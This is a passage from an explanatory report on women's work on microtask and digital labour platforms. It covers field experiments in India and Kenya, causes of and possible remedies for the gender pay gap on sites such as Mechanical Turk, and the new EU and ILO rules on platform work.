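A larger experiment in Mumbai tested whether better offices or higher pay could have as much effect as working from home. Suhani Jalota, who founded a women's charity in the city, ran it with Lisa Ho, who had also done research with her in West Bengal. Jalota's *What prevents Indian housewives from local flexible work opportunities?* describes how they recruited 3,200 married women without jobs in communities where the government had rehoused people from slums.

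The women did speech tasks on their phones for 60 days, either at home or in one of 35 new offices. The offices were for women only, were within a five-minute walk of home and allowed children. Each woman was randomly assigned a maximum monthly pay of $60, $150 or $300 for about two hours of work a day, six days a week, compared with an average household income of $250.

At home, 56 percent of women started the job, compared with 27 percent in the offices. Paying five times as much increased take-up by far less, if at all. Jalota first wrote that higher pay did not increase take-up, while Ho's 2025 summary gives an increase of 8 percentage points. *What Works for Her?* (Jalota and Ho, 2024) reports that increase for the office jobs.

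Husbands responded differently in a parallel experiment. The 860 men were about as likely to accept work in an office as at home, and about twice as likely to accept at the highest pay as at the lowest. Men might therefore take up much of the work if a platform opened to everyone and paid well.

Women with caring duties were as likely to accept office jobs as those without, so childcare did not explain why so many women refused them. In a follow-up, the researchers offered some women a job at home that required a two-minute visit to the office each day, and this requirement cut take-up by a quarter. One woman reported that her husband would let her work outside only "over his dead body". Jalota attributes 12 points of the 23-point gap in take-up between home and office jobs to having to leave home or be seen working, and 8 points to being unable to combine the job with housework. These figures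 are rough, because the main analysis covered only 221 women across five versions of the job.

Pay matters more to some other women in India. In *Breadwinning Norms*, Rajah and Talesara (2025) offered jobs at different salaries to 171 married women who had completed vocational training in healthcare. A 1 percent rise in salary increased the number of jobs they applied for by about 2 percent, even in conservative households. These women wanted placements, and the jobs were salaried. Low pay for microtasks may therefore do little to deter women who cannot leave home but could put off those with better options.

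#### What changed in the household

Paid work had some effects beyond earnings. In West Bengal, women who received a job offer became slightly less traditional in their views on women and work, mainly those who had been the most traditional. Their children were 9 percentage points more likely to say that their father had helped with housework or childcare at least once during the month. The women were also more likely to feel that their talents were used. More than a quarter of the women without an offer said their talents were not used at all.

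But the researchers found no significant effect on women's influence over household decisions or on their psychological wellbeing. In *How flexible jobs can help women*, a Hoover Institution interview, Jalota says that people in Mumbai still regarded women who worked at home as housewives, but saw those in the offices as working women. Home-based work may therefore bring women money without much challenging the belief that kept them at home. The change in attitudes in West Bengal is evidence against this, though it was small and the researchers measured it within weeks of the job ending.

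Earnings were also below the advertised maximum. Women in Mumbai worked an average of 43 hours over 18 days, well under half of what the 60 days allowed. At the lowest pay, about $1.15 an hour, that comes to about $50 in two months. Jalota adds that women on the lowest pay were more likely to drop out, so a wage that attracts workers may still be too low to keep them.

### Would an open platform have the same effect?

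The experiments resembled commercial microtask work in some respects. Clients had asked for these kinds of recordings, and the West Bengal study paid Karya's usual rate. But the researchers describe the pay in the Mumbai study as generous compared with other available jobs.

The greatest difference from open platforms was the supply of work. Many workers on open platforms say they cannot find enough tasks. Each woman in West Bengal had 1,000 tasks a week reserved for her, so she did not have to search for them or compete with strangers. If she stopped to feed a child, the tasks were still there when she came back. Recruiters also went to the women's homes to offer them the job, and the Mumbai team opened bank accounts for women who had none.

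Open platforms do not seem to reach many women like these, judging by the small share of women among the ILO's 2017 respondents in developing countries. Jalota says that women in Mumbai could in theory have used Mechanical Turk, but that many barriers kept them out. She and Ho list a lack of computers and awareness among the reasons few women do such work. The contrast suggests that the offer itself, with its guaranteed tasks and local help, produced much of the effect that the experiments attribute to flexible work.

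Langworthy and van der Meulen Rodgers (2026), in *Gender and Digital Platform Work During Turbulent Times*, cite research on Syrian refugee women in Jordan who got around limits on their movement by doing crowdwork. But poor internet connections, a lack of digital skills and banking services, and uncertainty about work permits kept many others from doing it.

Researchers have begun to test ways to help workers enter open marketplaces. J-PAL's *Using Digital Connectivity to Expand Global Job Opportunities for African Women* describes a pilot with 200 young African workers, 42 percent of them women, on the freelancing site Upwork. The programme teaches participants to set up profiles and to find and bid for suitable jobs. Freelancers need more of this help than microtask workers who read sentences aloud, so the results will apply only partly to microtasks.

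### Flexibility and inequality together

Langworthy and van der Meulen Rodgers argue that "contradictory forces converge" in the platform economy, which brings more women into paid work while also reproducing inequalities between women and men. Women remain concentrated in low-paid, flexible jobs and still do most of the unpaid care. In this view, women need flexible work largely because the care falls to them, so the flexibility and the inequality have a common source.

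Their article is a commentary on other people's research, and it covers driving, cleaning and care work as well as online tasks. Only part of its argument fits microtasks. Women and men on Mechanical Turk did much the same kinds of task, so differences in occupation can't be the main explanation for their pay gap. The argument does fit the evidence from West Bengal, where working at home brought many more women into paid work but also made them work more slowly.

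Langworthy and van der Meulen Rodgers also question how free the choice is, noting that people with care duties may end up on platforms because employers discriminate against them or ordinary jobs are scarce. If so, comparing a microtask worker with a woman who has no paid work sets a low standard. Meera may be better off than her sister but worse off than she would be if the office had offered her part-time hours. The gain in the Indian experiments is still real, but it doesn't show that the arrangement is fair.

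Employers could also use home-based microtasks as a reason not to adapt better jobs to people with children, which would hurt even women who don't do microtasks. This is speculation, and experiments that offer jobs to individual women could not detect such an effect.

### After the first few months

Some evidence supports the claim that microtask work leads to something better, but only over a short period. Two to three months after the first survey round ended in West Bengal, the researchers offered every woman another month-long job, again chosen at random. Some involved speech tasks, and others sewing masks or making jewellery. Women whose first offer had been more flexible than the second were 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to start the new job than women who got no first offer.

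Ho and colleagues call the first job a "gateway". The effect was clearest among women who had never worked for pay, at 7 percentage points. For office jobs it was 8 points, compared with a take-up of 19 percent among women without an earlier offer. These figures count women who were offered the first job whether or not they accepted it, so the effect on those who did the job may have been larger.

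The overall result is only just statistically significant. The second job also came from the same people as the first, so the women already knew that they paid on time and that the office was safe. The researchers accept that this trust may explain part of the effect. A woman who will go to an office run by people she knows may still refuse one run by a stranger, and the experiment did not test whether anyone found a job on her own.

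Jalota says in the Hoover Institution interview that she wants to study longer jobs next, because the ones she studied lasted one to three months. Childcare may matter more in a job that lasts years. Families that tolerate a month of recordings may object to permanent work, or they may get used to it.

The closest multi-year evidence comes from Nairobi. In *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) studied a company that does data work for AI. They randomly assigned applicants to training, to training with a referral for a job at the company, or to neither. J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya* reports that training and a referral together raised earnings by 37 percent among the 1,115 low-income young people in the trial. The jobs were in the company's own delivery centre, so the result shows that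 AI data work can raise incomes when it comes with training and an employer, which a woman who picks up tasks between chores at home does not have.

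## What could reduce the pay gap?

Nobody seems to have tested whether any remedy narrows the gap between women's and men's pay on a microtask platform. How much a remedy could narrow the gap depends on which cause it addresses. On Mechanical Turk, breaks and short sessions accounted for about half of the gap in batch work, and the choice of lower-paid surveys accounted for about a quarter of the gap in survey work. A remedy for one of these causes would do little about the other.

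### Would smaller tasks help?

Based on Adams-Prassl and colleagues' figures, the pay gap for similar tasks would shrink from about 16 to 9 percent if work patterns no longer put women at a disadvantage. Better task design would probably achieve only part of this. In the earlier example, 60 tasks paid $6 and took 108 minutes, plus 12 minutes lost per sitting. A man who finished them in two sittings would earn $2.73 an hour, and a woman who needed four would earn $2.31, or 15 percent less. If a new design halved the time lost per sitting, he would earn $3.00 an hour and she would earn $2.73, which is still 9 percent less.

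One possible design splits long tasks into pieces, so that a worker who has to stop is more likely to be between pieces. Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015), in *Break It Down*, tested this with 110 Americans recruited through Clickworker. Some added up ten prices on a receipt, some sorted seven lines of text, and some transcribed about 30 seconds of speech. Each person did the same kind of job four times, whole and in pieces, with and without interruptions. In the interrupted jobs, eight simple sums appeared about ten seconds apart, and each blocked the screen until the worker solved it.

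People made fewer mistakes on the split jobs, and 77 percent preferred them, but the split jobs took longer. Interruptions seemed to slow people down on whole jobs but not on split ones, though the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.10).

Splitting a job can also lower hourly pay, even if it makes interruptions less harmful. In the regression results, adding up a whole receipt took 55 seconds without interruptions and 68 seconds with them. The split version took 74 seconds even without interruptions, because people had to enter a running total after each price. (The article's text gives a larger difference between the two versions, 42 seconds instead of 19.) If each version paid ten cents, a worker would earn $4.86 an hour on the split receipt without interruptions, less than the $5.29 for the whole receipt with them. Transcription took about as long either way, perhaps because people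 already paused the recording as they typed, so splitting may suit it better.

The interruptions in the experiment lasted only about seven seconds each, and the researchers excluded anyone who left a task for more than ten seconds. A parent who spends ten minutes settling a baby has more time to forget what she was doing. Cheng and colleagues suggest that splitting tasks may help more when the tasks are larger. If so, it would matter more for the three-hour writing jobs in newer AI training than for two-minute image labels. No later experiment seems to have tested this with interruptions as long as those at home.

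### Saved work, longer timers and reserved batches

A save button would help mainly with long tasks, because a two-minute labeling task leaves little to save. In laboratory studies, visual cues helped people resume a task faster, so a platform could show a returning worker her last few answers. The software would probably cost little, but requesters would wait longer for tasks that workers pause.

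Longer timers also keep workers from losing pay when they are interrupted. If a ten-minute limit runs out while a worker is feeding a child, she isn't paid for the time she has already worked. Yin, Suri and Gray's experiment suggests that workers would use the extra freedom. But long timers also make it easier for one worker to accept twenty tasks at once and keep them from everyone else.

Longer timers could also widen the measured pay gap. A survey that a worker abandons pays nothing and does not count towards her effective hourly pay. If a longer limit lets her finish it after a long pause, she earns a dollar, but the pause counts as working time and lowers her effective hourly pay. Researchers who evaluate longer timers should therefore look at total earnings too.

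Reserving batches of tasks for individual workers would let them take a break without losing good tasks. A requester with 1,000 photographs could set aside 100 for each of ten workers for a day. But if two of them never came back, the requester would still have up to 200 unlabeled photographs the next day.

Reserving tasks for workers can save them from searching for new ones, but it apparently doesn't restore their speed. In the West Bengal experiment, women at home worked more slowly than those in the office, even though each woman had her own reserved tasks.

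### Showing what tasks really pay

Litman and colleagues point out that women chose lower-paid surveys even though requesters posted the payment and estimated duration of each one. Showing the same information as an hourly rate would probably change little.

A platform could instead show how long earlier workers took. This would help women most if men earn more partly because they know which surveys are shorter than advertised. It might then reduce the 14 cents an hour that Litman and colleagues attribute to task choice and some of the 32 cents they attribute to speed. The platform already has these times, but it would have to correct for tasks that waited in a queue.

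Better information could also widen the pay gap. If everyone can see which surveys pay $12 an hour, those surveys will fill faster, and a woman who checks the site between chores may miss them more often. In batch work, knowing the rate does not make anyone faster after a break. The women who used the Mechanical Turk plug-in could see hourly rates and still earned less than the men.

### Minimum rates

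A minimum rate would raise pay for the lowest-paid tasks, which women are somewhat more likely to accept. In the earlier example, five one-hour surveys paid $3, $4, $5, $6 and $7. Joan did all of them, while Peter refused the two that paid less than $5. A minimum of $5 an hour would affect only those two surveys.

| | Joan's hourly pay | Peter's hourly pay | Joan's total | Peter's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
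| No minimum | $5.00 | $6.00 | $25 | $18 |
| Requesters raise the two lowest payments to $5 | $5.60 | $5.60 | $28 | $28 |
| Requesters withdraw the two lowest-paid surveys | $6.00 | $6.00 | $18 | $18 |

The hourly gap disappears either way, but Joan is $7 worse off if requesters withdraw the surveys. Anyone who judged the rule only by the pay gap would count both outcomes as successes.

The effect of a minimum hourly rate also depends on how working time is measured. A requester can appear to meet the minimum by listing a fifteen-minute survey as a ten-minute one. Basing pay on the median recorded time would prevent this, but the slower half of workers would still earn less than the minimum, and women who are often interrupted would probably be over-represented in that half. Guaranteeing the minimum for every hour worked would protect them, but requesters would have to pay more.

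### Quotas in recruitment

Litman and colleagues propose that researchers use gender quotas, which fix the number of women and men who can take a survey, but they did not test the idea. Suppose a well-paid survey has 200 places and men would normally take 120 of them, perhaps because they check the site more often or respond faster. A quota of 100 for each sex would keep 20 more places open for women who log in later.

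If every survey had equal numbers of women and men, both groups would do the same mix of surveys, so their average advertised pay would be equal, whatever had caused the difference before. Men would also lose any advantage they had from finding surveys that took less time than stated.

A quota would get more women into surveys, but it would not stop interruptions from lowering their hourly pay. If a man finishes a $1 survey in ten minutes and a woman needs twelve because she is interrupted, he earns $6 an hour and she earns $5. A quota would achieve even less on batch work, where women and men already did similar tasks and most of the gap came from speed.

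Academic researchers have their own reason to use quotas, since a balanced sample may give better results. But women did 51.4 percent of the tasks in Litman and colleagues' data, so an even split would slightly reduce their share of the work while raising the average pay for the tasks they do. Requesters would also need a way to select workers by sex, which would weaken the anonymity that now makes discrimination difficult.

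### What new European and international rules cover

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides. It applies only to work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so a woman in Caracas who works for a French platform cannot benefit. It also covers only platforms that organise the work and use automated systems to monitor people or help make decisions about them.

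Self-employed workers get only part of the directive's protection. *'Not the usual gig'* (Countouris and De Stefano, 2025) distinguishes between the directive's "platform workers", who have or should have an employment relationship, and the broader category of everyone who performs platform work. The rules on data and automated decisions apply to the broader category, but the employment rights apply only to platform workers.

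Some workers who are classified as self-employed may gain employee status. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. It is unclear how often this will help microtask workers. They choose their own tasks and hours, which counts against employee status, but a platform can still control them through ratings, monitoring and access to work.

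The ILO has a wider reach. Its member states decided in 2025 to prepare a convention and a recommendation, according to Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*. OnLabor, a labour-law blog, reports that the first negotiations settled little beyond definitions and scope. On 12 June 2026 the ILO adopted Convention No. 193 by 406 votes to 8. It covers online and self-employed workers, but Eurofound (2026), an EU agency, notes that it binds only countries that have ratified it.

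The table shows what the two texts offer a self-employed microtask worker.

| | EU directive | ILO convention |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum pay | None | None, but governments must consider it |
| Information | How automated systems affect her work, and the grounds for refusing payment | Her pay and deductions, and how automated systems affect her work |
| Refused payment | Written reasons and a right to a review, if an automated system took or supported the decision | A review "as appropriate", if an automated system generated the decision |
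| Closure of her account | A human must decide | A review "as appropriate", with human involvement |
| Her data | A right to take her ratings to another platform | A right to see, correct and erase personal data |

In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026), who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, argues that even the duty to consider minimum pay is a clear step forward for self-employed workers. However, a government could meet this duty by considering a minimum and deciding against it.

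Most of these rights would affect the pay gap only indirectly. With portable ratings, a woman who changes platforms might not have to build up a new record, although the directive does not oblige the new platform to recognise her old ratings. Platforms must also let workers contact one another privately, which could help workers who are short of time find out which requesters pay well. The directive is weak on rejections, because the right to written reasons may not apply if a requester reads an answer and rejects it without automated help.

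The European Union also requires platforms to give figures on average hours and income to authorities and workers' representatives who request them. These figures could fill some of the gaps in the evidence since 2017, but platforms do not have to break them down by sex.

Employee status could reduce the pay gap much more, because an employee paid by the hour earns the same even when she works slowly. It might also bring fixed hours, though fixed hours did little to deter women in West Bengal from home-based work.

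For now, most Europeans cannot rely on national laws implementing the directive. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass them, and Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that all but four missed the date. Three of the four are Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, which Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) named the day before the deadline in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which is listed in the keywords of Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) ("Only four countries met the deadline").

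France, where Tubaro and colleagues did their survey, was still drafting its law to implement the EU directive on gig workers' status, and Germany had not published a draft. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that delay.

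### Would better pay mean fewer tasks?

The main objection to minimum rates and stricter rules is that requesters may post less work. Tasks are already scarce, and a woman who can only work at home may have no other work to replace them.

A minimum pay rate can reduce the number of tasks without reducing workers' total earnings. A requester with $1,000 can buy 10,000 labels at ten cents each. If a minimum rate raises the price to 12.5 cents, the same money buys 8,000 labels. Workers as a group still receive $1,000, but do a fifth less work. Their total earnings fall only if requesters cut their budgets. Requesters may not do so if they have been paying less than the labels are worth to them, which is possible where workers have few other sources of work.

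A pay floor could lead requesters to cut their budgets if they can get the same labels from an AI system or move the work to a country without the rule. This risk is greater for simple image labels than for surveys and voice recordings, where requesters want real people. No study of a microtask platform seems to have measured how requesters respond to a pay floor, so the size of the loss is unknown.

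A minimum rate could reduce women's share of the work even if the total amount of work stays the same, because in Mumbai higher pay attracted men much more than it did women. Combining the minimum rate with batches or places reserved for workers who cannot respond at once would reduce this risk.

### Childcare and shared housework

In *Digital labour platforms herald a new era for working women*, Beghini and Pozzan (2022), both of the ILO, argue for public care services and for men to do more of the unpaid care. Their proposals address a likely cause of the interruptions, but the article does not test them, and the effect of childcare on microtask earnings remains unmeasured.

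The closest evidence that childcare could narrow the gap comes from the West Bengal office, where women worked faster and did not have their children with them, though the office itself may also have helped. The effect of childcare may be limited, since mothers in the American records still earned 18 percent less than fathers after Adams-Prassl and colleagues adjusted for tasks and work patterns. Some of the remaining gap may come from interruptions that the logs missed, so childcare could help more than these figures suggest. It would not help childless women who choose lower-paid surveys.

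Childcare might not bring many more women into jobs outside the home. Many women in Mumbai turned down office work even though they could bring their children.

Sharing housework costs no public money, but it matters which tasks the father takes on. An hour of laundry gives the mother more time, but she is interrupted just as often if she still answers every call from the children. If he looks after the children from eight to ten, she can label photographs for two hours without stopping. The Indian experiments did not test whether more help from fathers raised women's pay.

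A worker who earns $3 an hour cannot pay for a nursery out of her earnings, so somebody else has to cover most of the cost. If the state pays, she may use the freed hours to take an office job at $9 an hour and give up microtasks. She would then earn three times as much per hour, though the pay gap on the platform might not change.
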